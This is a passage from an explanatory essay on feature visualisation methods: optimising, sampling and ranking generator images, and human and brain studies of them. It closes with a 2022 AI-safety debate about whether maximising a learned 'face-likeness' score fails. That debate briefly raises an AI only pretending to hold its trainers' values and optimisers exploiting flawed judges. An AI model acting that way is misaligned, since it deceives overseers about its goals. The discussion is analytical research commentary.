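To test how much the generator contributes, Nguyen and colleagues trained three networks, each on 1,000 ordinary ImageNet classes and 1,000 altered copies of them. They cut the copied images into quarters and shuffled the pieces for one network, swapped the colour channels for another, and blurred the images for the third. Searches for the ordinary classes mostly produced normal-looking objects, while searches for the altered classes produced cut-up objects, wrong colours and washed-out details, so the neurons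 determined much of what the images showed.

The test also shows an advantage of optimisation over ranking. A generator trained on ordinary photographs would almost never produce a shuffled dog by chance, so ranking samples would probably miss what those neurons had learned. The same generator worked well for a network of CaffeNet's type trained on photographs of places. Its images were worse for GoogLeNet and worse still for ResNet, whose designs differ more from CaffeNet's.

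### From maximising to sampling

The images from deep generator networks varied little. For the class "cardoon", a thistle-like plant, nearly all were close-ups of one plant against a green background. Nguyen, Clune and colleagues point out in *Plug & Play Generative Networks* (2016) that these images closely resembled the nine real training photographs that most activated the cardoon neuron. Random photographs of cardoons were much more varied.

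Plug and Play Generative Networks aim to restore the variety. With $h$ for the generator's input and $c$ for the chosen class, each update is

$$h_{t+1} = h_t + \epsilon_1 \frac{\partial \log p(h_t)}{\partial h_t} + \epsilon_2 \frac{\partial \log p(c \mid h_t)}{\partial h_t} + \text{noise of size } \epsilon_3.$$

The $\epsilon_1$ term moves the image towards more typical ones, the $\epsilon_2$ term makes the classifier more confident in the class, and the noise helps the search reach different images. Plain pixel optimisation uses only the $\epsilon_2$ term. The method estimates the gradient of $\log p(h)$ with a network that reconstructs its input. The difference between the reconstruction and the input points towards more typical values.

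The results were more diverse and often nearly photorealistic. For one neuron that earlier researchers had identified as a face detector, the images included human faces, dog faces and objects that barely resembled a face, such as the windows of a house. But the version with the best images set $\epsilon_1$ to 0.00001, $\epsilon_2$ to 1 and $\epsilon_3$ to $10^{-17}$. With so little noise, it resembles gradient ascent more than faithful sampling. When Nguyen and colleagues replaced the classifier with a captioning network, they still got some images that people couldn't recognise but that matched the caption according to the network.

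Proper sampling was the aim of Xu, Acuña and Duvenaud, in *Generating Class-conditional Images with Gradient-based Inference*. They observed that maximisation often gives oversaturated "super-stimuli" that don't represent the class. They used the generator from the 2016 work, with a normal prior over its input, and sampled from

$$p(z \mid c) \propto p(c \mid G(z))\, p(z).$$

One sampling method takes a gradient step, adds random noise matched to the step size, and then accepts or rejects the move. With this acceptance rule, the sequence of vectors, called a Markov chain, settles into the target distribution if it runs long enough. The images were more varied, such as a beacon at sunset and a lipstick surrounded by other make-up.

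This chain took 6,000 iterations instead of 200. Xu and colleagues also scored the images with a GAN's discriminator. The average log-probability of being real was −6.0 for maximisation with clipping and −9.8 for this chain, which had no clipping. That gap corresponds to a factor of about 44 in probability, although they describe the scores as very close. With clipping, the chain scored −5.5, slightly better than maximisation.

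### A hard cutoff or a soft preference

Ranking also samples from a distribution of high-scoring images, but with a cutoff. Zhou, Luo and colleagues (2026), in *A Distributional View for Visual Mechanistic Interpretability*, argue for a soft preference instead,

$$q(x) \propto p(x)\, e^{\beta a(x)},$$

where a larger $\beta$ favours high activations more strongly. They prove that, of all distributions with the same average activation, this one has the smallest KL divergence from the original.

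For example, if activations follow a standard normal distribution, the top 25 of 10,000 samples have an average score of about 3.1 and a divergence of 6.0 nats. The soft version reaches the same average with a divergence of 4.8 nats, but about 38% of its images would score below the cutoff for the top 25.

The soft version also lacks the ranking's protection against rare flaws. It would make an artefact with a score of 6 about a million times as likely, while ranking can multiply the expected share of such images by at most 400. Someone worried about artefacts might reasonably prefer the cutoff despite its larger divergence.

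Zhou and colleagues also object that a cutoff is unstable, because the divergence between two cut distributions can be infinite even when the cutoffs are very close. This matters less in practice, because extending a grid from 25 images to 26 adds one picture and leaves the others unchanged. Their more practical objection is that many selected images lie just above the cutoff, so a grid may mostly show moderate examples of what the unit responds to.

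Zhou and colleagues draw from the soft distribution by adding the gradient of the activation to each denoising step of a diffusion model. They compared this method with MACO, which optimises an image without a generator, and with DiffExplainer, which optimises a text prompt. Carnemolla and colleagues also optimise a text prompt. Zhou and colleagues argue that prompt-based methods struggle with internal features that are hard to describe in words.

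For 100 features of a DINOv3 network, four people rated how clearly each method's images showed a shared concept, on a scale from 1 to 4. The average was 2.92 for the guided diffusion model, 1.92 for MACO and 1.95 for DiffExplainer. The raters didn't score photographs or ranked samples, so the study doesn't show whether guidance is better than selection.

Selection can also be applied to images generated with guidance. For example, *Transformer brain encoders explain human high-level visual responses* (2025) used a guided diffusion model to generate 200 images for each group of brain regions, and displayed the five with the highest predicted response.

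### Tuning a search for singing

An optimiser's settings can matter more than the generator it searches. In *GAN-based Generation and Automatic Selection of Explanations for Neural Networks* (2019), Mishra, Stoller and colleagues studied a classifier that detects singing in 1.6-second excerpts of music. The classifier receives each excerpt as a spectrogram, which shows how much energy the sound has at each frequency over time. The researchers trained a GAN on spectrograms of pop music from a different collection, then adjusted its 128 latent numbers to produce inputs that maximised the classifier's output. They used the output before its conversion to a probability because the probability saturated after a few steps, which left the search with almost no gradient.

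The objective used $\log p(z)$ as a substitute for the probability of the generated spectrogram. Mishra and colleagues assume that the two are roughly proportional for a well-trained generator. This assumption leaves out how much the generator stretches or compresses the latent space. If a wide region of latent vectors produces nearly the same sound, that sound is common even if each vector has a low density.

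They tried three step sizes, three values of $\lambda$ and three numbers of steps, or 27 settings, and generated 50 examples with each. To compare the settings without listening to every example, they measured how far the generated activations were from those of the 50 highest-scoring real excerpts. With $\mu$ for the mean and $v$ for the variance of the real ($r$) and generated ($g$) activations, the distance is

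$$D = (\mu_r - \mu_g)^2 + v_r + v_g - 2\sqrt{v_r v_g}.$$

A good setting should match both the average and the spread. If the search is too weak, the activations are too low, and if it is too strong, they exceed anything that real music produces.

| Setting | Step size | $\lambda$ | Steps | Distance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Best | 0.01 | 0.001 | 100 | 1.654 |
| Median | 0.01 | 0.01 | 500 | 35.880 |
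| Worst | 0.1 | 0.001 | 1,000 | 1557.733 |

The best setting changed the initial spectrograms only slightly. In four examples, activations that started between −3.5 and 1.6 rose to between 3.0 and 6.1. The changed spectrograms had more of the harmonic content typical of voices, less energy below the vocal range and fewer drum hits. The worst setting produced extremely sparse spectrograms, with peak energies ten times those of real ones and activations as high as 78.

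The best and worst settings used the same $\lambda$, so the penalty can't explain the difference between them. The difference probably comes from how far the latent vector moved. The optimiser, Adam, changes each latent number by at most about the step size per step. The best setting could therefore change each number by no more than about 1 in total, which is the standard deviation of the prior, but the worst could change it by up to 100.

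The distance compares activations, not sounds, so it would miss an unrealistic spectrogram that produced an ordinary activation. Mishra and colleagues judged that the distance ranked the settings sensibly, but left larger listening tests for later work.

Ranking needs no step size or penalty, although the number of samples still determines how extreme the results are. The same distance could also be useful with ranking. If the top 50 generated samples score much lower than the top 50 photographs, the generator may be missing something the unit responds to. If they score much higher, artefacts are a possible reason.

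### Quirks that survive a generator

A search can go wrong even when its results are less obviously unnatural than those spectrograms. In *Adversarial robustness does not entail human-aligned categorization*, Reznik, Sipper and colleagues (2026) looked for images on which pairs of classifiers confidently disagreed. They used four ImageNet classifiers trained to resist adversarial examples, so that small pixel changes would rarely alter the labels they assigned.

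For each search, Reznik and colleagues chose two classifiers and two classes, such as "lion" and "golden retriever". CMA-ES then adjusted BigGAN's 128 latent numbers and the mixture of the two class labels to find an image that one classifier would label a lion and the other a golden retriever. Whenever the latent vector was longer than 11.5, they scaled it back to that length, which is just above the average of 11.3 for random vectors. Each search scored 22 images per generation for up to 500 generations, or up to 11,000 images. The most successful searches supplied 1,008 images for the experiment.

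Sixty people then chose between the two labels, with ten people judging each image. A person's answer matched the majority choice of the other nine 85.0% to 86.8% of the time. Each classifier matched people's choices only 48.6% to 51.3% of the time on the images made to expose its disagreements. Even on images where all ten people agreed, no classifier did much better than chance.

Part of this result follows from the design. The two classifiers always gave opposite answers, so exactly one of them matched each person, and the average across all four had to be 50%. The experiment could still have shown that one classifier was usually right and the others wrong, but none stood out.

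People classified the object-like forms in the images consistently, yet on every image at least one classifier preferred a label that most people judged wrong. Using a generator and capping latent length therefore doesn't stop a search from exploiting a classifier's mistakes. Someone who maximised a "lion" output this way could get a picture that most people would call a golden retriever.

Many of the mistakes were specific to the classifiers under attack. On images made to cause disagreement between two other classifiers, each of the four matched people's judgements 64.6% to 72.0% of the time. Seventeen further robust classifiers averaged 67.3%. Scoring an optimised image with a classifier not used in the search is therefore a useful check, although the remaining gap shows that different classifiers share some mistakes.

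Despite the cap, these images aren't typical BigGAN samples, because the searches gave BigGAN a blend of two class labels instead of the usual one. The searches were also designed to find disagreements, so maximising a single output might cause fewer errors. Ranking random samples can also select a classifier's mistakes, but only those that turn up by chance. Reznik and colleagues didn't compare their searches with random sampling, so their results don't measure how much safer sampling would be.

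### Which images help people predict a unit's response?

A realistic image is useful only if it helps someone understand the unit. Borowski, Zimmermann and colleagues tested this in *Exemplary Natural Images Explain CNN Activations Better than State-of-the-Art Feature Visualization* (2020), using units from Inception V1, an ImageNet classifier. Participants saw nine images that strongly activated a unit and nine that activated it very little, then chose which of two new photographs would activate it more.

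Ten participants were right 92% of the time with photographs as the examples and 82% of the time with images from a popular pixel-based optimisation method. On the trials they got right, they were also about 3.7 seconds faster with photographs. In a second experiment with 23 people, the scores were 91% with photographs and 72% with optimised images. When participants saw only one strongly activating image, they scored 73% with a photograph and about 65% with an optimised image. Experts did no better than other participants.

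The new images were always photographs, which could favour photographs as examples. Borowski and colleagues reply that people mainly want to know how a unit behaves on natural inputs. Geirhos and colleagues suggest that the result could also arise because real and optimised images take different processing paths, as described earlier.

The advantage disappeared in a harder test. Zimmermann, Borowski and colleagues (2021), in *How Well do Feature Visualizations Support Causal Understanding of CNN Activations?*, showed people two copies of a photograph, each with a square covering a different part, and asked which copy would activate the unit more. People were right 60% of the time with no examples and about 67% of the time with optimised images. Photographs and mixtures of the two gave almost the same result as optimised images.

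One explanation is that people could do the earlier task by judging overall resemblance. A person who sees nine photographs of dogs can choose the new photograph with a dog in it without knowing which part of the dog the unit responds to. To predict the effect of covering part of an image, they need to know whether the unit responds to the eyes, the ears or the grass. Photographs and optimised images both gave limited help with that.

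A later experiment used the same kind of task to test MACO, a method that Zhou and colleagues also used for comparison. *Sparks of Explainability* (2025) reports that, among 174 participants, both the type of visualisation and the network affected how often people chose correctly. The experiment compared MACO with older optimised images and with no images, but not with photographs, so it does not show whether MACO images or photographs help more.

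Newer networks may be harder to interpret than results from Inception V1 suggest. *Capability ≠ Interpretability* (2026) tested how well 377 people could describe features from six vision transformers and predict where those features would respond in a new image. Features from general-purpose models such as DINOv3 and CLIP were consistently harder to interpret than those from classifiers of similar size trained with labels.

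None of these experiments used ranked samples from a generator. Such samples should have some of the advantages of photographs, because they can show complete, realistic scenes, but they may also contain the generator's artefacts. A researcher can test a grid of samples by showing it to someone and asking them which photograph in each of several new pairs the classifier responds to more strongly. If they chose correctly for 80 of 100 pairs, the 95% confidence interval for their accuracy would be about 72% to 88%.

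### Selected and generated images in the brain

Neuroscientists have compared photographs with optimised images by measuring brain responses to both. *Human brain responses are modulated when exposed to optimized natural images* used a model of the brain to rank 72,000 photographs by the response it predicted in a chosen region, and used BigGAN-deep to optimise images for the same region. Six people then viewed the 40 top-ranked photographs and 40 optimised images for each of three regions while a scanner recorded their brain activity.

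The regions respond mainly to faces, bodies and written words. Photographs and generated images both produced stronger responses than images chosen for an average predicted response. The difference between photographs and generated images wasn't significant in the face and body regions, but photographs produced the stronger response in the word region.

The generator's limits probably explain this. BigGAN-deep made objects that normally carry writing, such as speedometers and bottles, but the writing was unreadable. The photographs included road signs with clear text. A ranking that used this generator would probably have the same problem.

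Optimised images produced stronger responses in a face region at the front of the temporal lobe in both of the study's scanning sessions, even though the search had targeted a different face region. The researchers suggest that the unfamiliar faces may have drawn more attention, or that repeated adjustment can fit an image to a person's brain more closely than selection from a fixed set. The study had only six participants, too few to settle which explanation is right.

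### Choosing between the methods

Photographs are the best starting point when the researcher has a large collection that resembles the classifier's real inputs. They need no generator, and in Borowski's experiments they helped people more than pixel-optimised images did. Generated samples are more useful when the collection is small, private or missing combinations that the generator can produce. Latent optimisation is useful for finding the strongest possible response, or for studying features that random samples almost never contain. Its results are best treated as hypotheses to test on other images.

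Sampling takes less computation than optimisation when many units are studied. A gradient step takes roughly three times as much computation as generating and scoring an image, because it also has to work backwards through both networks. Optimising 25 images for one unit, with 200 steps each, therefore takes about as much computation as generating and scoring 15,000 samples, which is close to an ordinary run of 10,000. But one run of 10,000 can serve 1,000 units, since a single pass of each image through the classifier gives all their activations, while optimisation would need 25,000 separate searches.

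| | Ranking photographs | Ranking generated samples | Latent optimisation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Realism | Real images | Depends on the generator, with a limit on how much ranking can multiply rare flaws | Depends on the generator, the penalty and when the search stops |
| Reach | The highest scorer in the collection | Usually grows slowly with more samples, and can include scenes missing from the collection | Can go far beyond the scores of photographs and random samples |
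| Cost | One classifier pass per photograph, reusable for every unit | Generation and one classifier pass per sample, reusable for every unit | Often hundreds of steps per image, with new searches for each unit |
| Need for gradients | None | None | Usually, though evolutionary searches need only scores |
| Main failure | The collection lacks revealing images, or features always occur together | The generator's gaps and artefacts look like the unit's preferences | The search exploits the classifier's mistakes or finds unrepresentative extremes |

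## The dispute over the most face-like image

In 2022, AI safety researchers disagreed about whether face generators are evidence that machines can learn human values. Much of the dispute was about the difference between sampling images and searching for the image with the highest score. It began when Katja Grace (2022), in *Counterarguments to the basic AI x-risk case*, listed gaps she saw in the usual argument that superhuman AI would probably cause a catastrophe.

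One step in that argument is that human values are fragile. Eliezer Yudkowsky, a co-founder of MIRI, argued in 2009 that leaving a single thing out of a description of what people want could ruin the result. If the description left out boredom, for example, the preferred future might be one perfect moment repeated again and again. Grace objects that this example leaves out a whole component, so it implies little about the smaller errors to expect from a system trained on a lot of data.

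By the same reasoning, she writes, human faces are fragile, because a face without a nose doesn't look like a typical face. Yet almost none of the faces on This Person Does Not Exist, a website that shows StyleGAN samples, are blatantly abnormal. She shows eight without picking out the best, and admits that she once saw a face made of neon green goo. A child drawing from memory might forget the nose, just as a person writing down human values might forget boredom, but a network that learns from examples tends to make other kinds of mistakes.

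Grace argues that the danger from AI depends on whether its values would be close enough to human ones, and that nobody knows how close they need to be. She doesn't conclude that AI is safe, and she allows that a system might only pretend to have the values its trainers wanted, in which case its real values could be almost anything.

### Soares's reply

Ronny Fernandez, who had found Grace's argument about values persuasive, asked Nate Soares of MIRI for a response on Twitter. On this point Soares wrote, "wake me when the allegedly maximally-facelike image looks human". He later explained that AI systems can work out what a face is, but the most face-like thing they can find doesn't look much like a human face. He called this one objection among many. Another concerned whether anyone can make a system pursue a human concept once the system has learned it.

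A short calculation shows why the highest score might matter. Let $U(s)$ be how good an outcome $s$ really is, and $U'(s)$ a learned estimate. Suppose the two never differ by more than $\delta$. If $s^*$ is the best outcome and $s'$ the one with the highest estimate, then

$$U(s') \ge U'(s') - \delta \ge U'(s^*) - \delta \ge U(s^*) - 2\delta.$$

The outcome with the highest estimate is therefore at most $2\delta$ worse than the best one, which supports Grace's view that small errors can be harmless. But the proof holds only if the error is small for every outcome, and training on examples makes it small only on average, for outcomes like the examples. Searching for the highest estimate tends to pick outcomes whose estimates are too high, and one large overestimate can be enough to make the search pick the wrong outcome.

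### Whether a generator maximises anything

Several commenters thought Soares had misdescribed face generators. StyleGAN turns random numbers into a face without comparing candidates or searching for a high score. Making a generator larger and training it on more images makes its faces more realistic, not more extreme.

One commenter made the same case for diffusion models. Very strong guidance does produce bizarre images, but users choose that setting and have no reason to choose it. The commenter suggested that future AI systems could plan in a similar way, by sampling from

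$$p(\text{plan} \mid \text{target}) \propto p(\text{plan})\; p(\text{target} \mid \text{plan}).$$

The first factor favours plans that could happen, and the second favours plans that the system expects to meet the target. A grotesque face would correspond to a plan too unrealistic to work. The dangerous error would be more like asking for a picture of a happy child and getting a photorealistic corpse, because the second factor couldn't distinguish good plans from bad ones. The commenter was optimistic about avoiding this, since networks could recognise images very well long before they could generate realistic ones.

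Whether that optimism is justified depends on how the system uses the recogniser. Reznik and colleagues' searches exposed classifiers' mistakes even though BigGAN generated every candidate. A plan that doesn't work as predicted could also do damage.

Soares's defenders agreed that generators don't maximise a face score, and argued that this makes them a poor comparison. Someone who wants an excellent essay gains little from a model that writes typical ones. The system has to identify the best essay, and its ratings have to stay accurate even when it searches hard for an essay it will rate highly. Similarly, people would want a learned measure of human values that an AI could use to choose actions. Making a measure reliable under that kind of selection is much harder than modelling typical examples.

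Another commenter doubted that an agent with good values would search in this way. A person who wants a good relationship doesn't look for whatever would most strongly activate their concept of one. People may have the same weakness as classifiers, since an image optimised to activate someone's face-detecting circuits would probably look strange too. If so, a concept can be useful even though its strongest trigger is absurd, as long as the agent doesn't search for that trigger.

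### Optimising against a fixed discriminator

In a recorded conversation with Fernandez, the researcher Ege Erdil supported Soares's point with an example from GAN training. If engineers freeze the generator and keep training the discriminator, it soon learns to detect the generator's images. If they freeze the discriminator and keep training the generator, the generator eventually learns to produce images that exploit a defect in the discriminator. These images look obviously wrong to people, but the discriminator accepts them. Erdil was fairly sure the image with the highest possible discriminator score wouldn't look like a face.

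Erdil had heard of the same failure in protein design. Researchers can train a classifier to predict some property of a protein from its structure, freeze the classifier, and search for the structure with the best predicted value. The result is garbage because the search goes outside the range of proteins the classifier was trained on.

A commenter asked why anyone would freeze the discriminator, since training both networks together avoids the problem. Erdil replied that people avoid freezing it because they know doing so fails. The example was meant to show the danger of connecting a powerful optimiser to a model that is unreliable outside its training data.

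Training the networks together works for faces partly because mistakes do little harm. Erdil guessed that one or two in a million of the website's faces would look very unrealistic. That hardly matters there, but it could matter a great deal for a system whose mistakes might be irreversible. Fernandez added that people recognise faces almost perfectly but can't judge plans nearly as well. A bad plan could look excellent to everyone who checked it, and retraining wouldn't correct a mistake nobody had noticed.

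They disagreed about how reassuring a low error rate would be. Fernandez had thought that most superintelligent systems would aim for a worthless future, so one mistake in a million would be a great improvement. Erdil wasn't reassured, because many such systems would each make many decisions. Yet Erdil was less worried about AI overall than Grace was. In *Unfalsifiable stories of doom*, Barnett, Erdil and Besiroglu (2025) later criticised Yudkowsky and Soares's case for expecting catastrophe. One can accept the argument about discriminators without accepting Soares's wider conclusions.

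A discriminator's score is also an odd measure of how face-like an image is. Even an ideal discriminator would give its highest scores to the kind of real face that the generator most underproduces, which need not be a typical face. For an image that appears in neither the photographs nor the generator's output, the formula for an ideal discriminator divides zero by zero, so training doesn't determine the score. A network trained to separate faces from other objects would match Soares's wording better, but training wouldn't determine its scores for images unlike any in its training data either.

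### Setting the latent vector to zero

One commenter suggested that "most face-like" could mean the point of highest probability density in the generator's latent space. With a Gaussian prior, that means setting every latent number to zero. The commenter posted the result from StyleGAN2-ADA, a later version of StyleGAN2, and described such faces as perfectly normal.

The picture answers a different question from Soares's, because no network scored it for being a face. Nor is it necessarily the most probable image, as another commenter pointed out. Suppose the generator is invertible, so that each image comes from exactly one latent vector with as many numbers as the image. The density of an image is then

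$$p(x) = \frac{p(z)}{\left|\det \dfrac{\partial G}{\partial z}\right|}, \qquad x = G(z).$$

The denominator measures how much the generator stretches the space around $z$. If the generator stretches the region around zero more than a region further out, an image from further out can have the higher density. The commenter suggested repeating the test with a normalizing flow, a type of generator designed to be invertible.

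The most probable item can be a poor example of its kind. A third commenter said that the most probable essay under a language model would be a single word. The zero vector is also an unreliable choice for some generators, such as the diffusion model in the example from Bodin and colleagues.

### Where ranking falls between the two sides

Soares's test requires selecting images by their face score. Ranking 10,000 GAN faces by that score would do this, but only among images the generator already produces, which are the kind Grace used as evidence.

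| Procedure | Images it can return | Role of the face score |
|---|---|---|
| Setting the latent vector to zero | One fixed image | None |
| Drawing random samples | The generator's ordinary output | None |
| Ranking 10,000 samples | The generator's ordinary output | Picks the winner |
| Latent optimisation | Any image the generator can make | Guides the search |
| Pixel optimisation | Any image at all | Guides the search |

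Grace's evidence comes from the second row, and Soares's test, taken literally, belongs in the last. A version of the calculation about $U$ and $U'$ also applies to the middle row. Best-of-$N$ selection makes any image at most $N$ times as likely, so the winner's expected error is at most $N$ times the average error over the generator's output. A small average error therefore offers some protection, but less as $N$ grows.

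Suppose the highest-scoring of 10,000 images looks like a normal person. By the $3/N$ rule, the researcher could be 95% confident that fewer than about three in 10,000 of the generator's images are distorted faces that outscore every normal one. That would be some evidence that high-scoring images tend to look human when selection is mild.

A normal-looking winner from 10,000 images would be weak evidence that a stronger search wouldn't produce a grotesque one. Choosing one image from 10,000 is equivalent to halving the set of candidates about 13 times. XDream's evolved image for a CaffeNet unit had a score of roughly one in $10^{18}$ if activations are normally distributed, which is equivalent to about 60 halvings. Even then, XDream was limited to images that its generator could make.

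A distorted top-ranked image would be more informative, because it would show the score failing after only mild selection. Grace could still be right that distorted samples are rare, since one in 10,000 is enough to rank first. A stronger search, if it worked, would find an image that scored at least as high, but that image might be a normal face.

In a better experiment, the researcher would use the same face score for the last three rows of the table and ask people which winning images show a human face. The answers could show how much selection it takes before the winners stop looking human. Repeating the experiment with a second, independently trained face classifier would show whether the failures were specific to the first.

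No one in the 2022 exchange reported such a run. The participants only predicted what the highest-scoring face would look like. One expected it to be at least as strange as the images from DeepDream, an early pixel-optimisation method, but admitted to not having tried it.

In a related study, Grissom and colleagues ranked real photographs by score to find out what StyleGAN3's discriminator associates with human faces. Besides the preferences for brightness and pink hair described earlier, they found a trend in average colour when they grouped 60,000 photographs by score. The averages went from darker to lighter skin tones as the score rose, but the highest-scoring group had a reddish colour that is not typical of skin. Selecting for this score therefore moves away from typical photographs even when every candidate is real, though it couldn't have produced an inhuman face because all the candidates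 were photographs of people.

### Unusual good outcomes

One of Soares's defenders argued that staying close to a generator's ordinary output sacrifices quality for typicality, which is acceptable for faces because good faces are common in the training data. But good futures might look very strange today, and a planner that stayed close to familiar plans couldn't reach them. The commenter also predicted that a classifier would struggle to guide a diffusion model to a good face if the model had been trained on every kind of image except faces.

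ProbeGAN only partly tests that prediction. It generated unseen classes, but its training included the classifier's score, so it didn't stay close to a generator trained only on real images.

Erdil raised a similar objection to systems that learn which actions people would take. Such a system might work much faster than a person, but it would miss good plans that no person would think of and repeat people's mistakes. Erdil added that copying people doesn't exclude every dangerous action, even in a quantilizer, because a person might well try to build a machine that maximises some goal.

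The commenter who had proposed planning by diffusion replied that a planner needn't learn only from human behaviour. It could use its model of the world to simulate the results of its own plans, then train on those simulated futures. Plans that were once unusual would gradually become typical for it. The commenter accepted that engineers would have to keep retraining the part that judges the plans, and suggested testing the system in a closed simulation first.

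This would let the planner reach unfamiliar outcomes, but it weakens the protection that came from staying close to familiar ones. Suppose the planner generates a huge number of plans each round, keeps the top 1%, and learns to produce plans like them. A flawed kind of plan can then become up to 100 times as common each round. If one plan in a million has a flaw that always earns a high score, the share could rise to one in 10,000 after the first round, one in 100 after the second, and nearly all after the third. Retraining the judge could stop this if somebody noticed the flaw. If the planner's model of the world contains the same mistake, simulating more futures won't reveal it.
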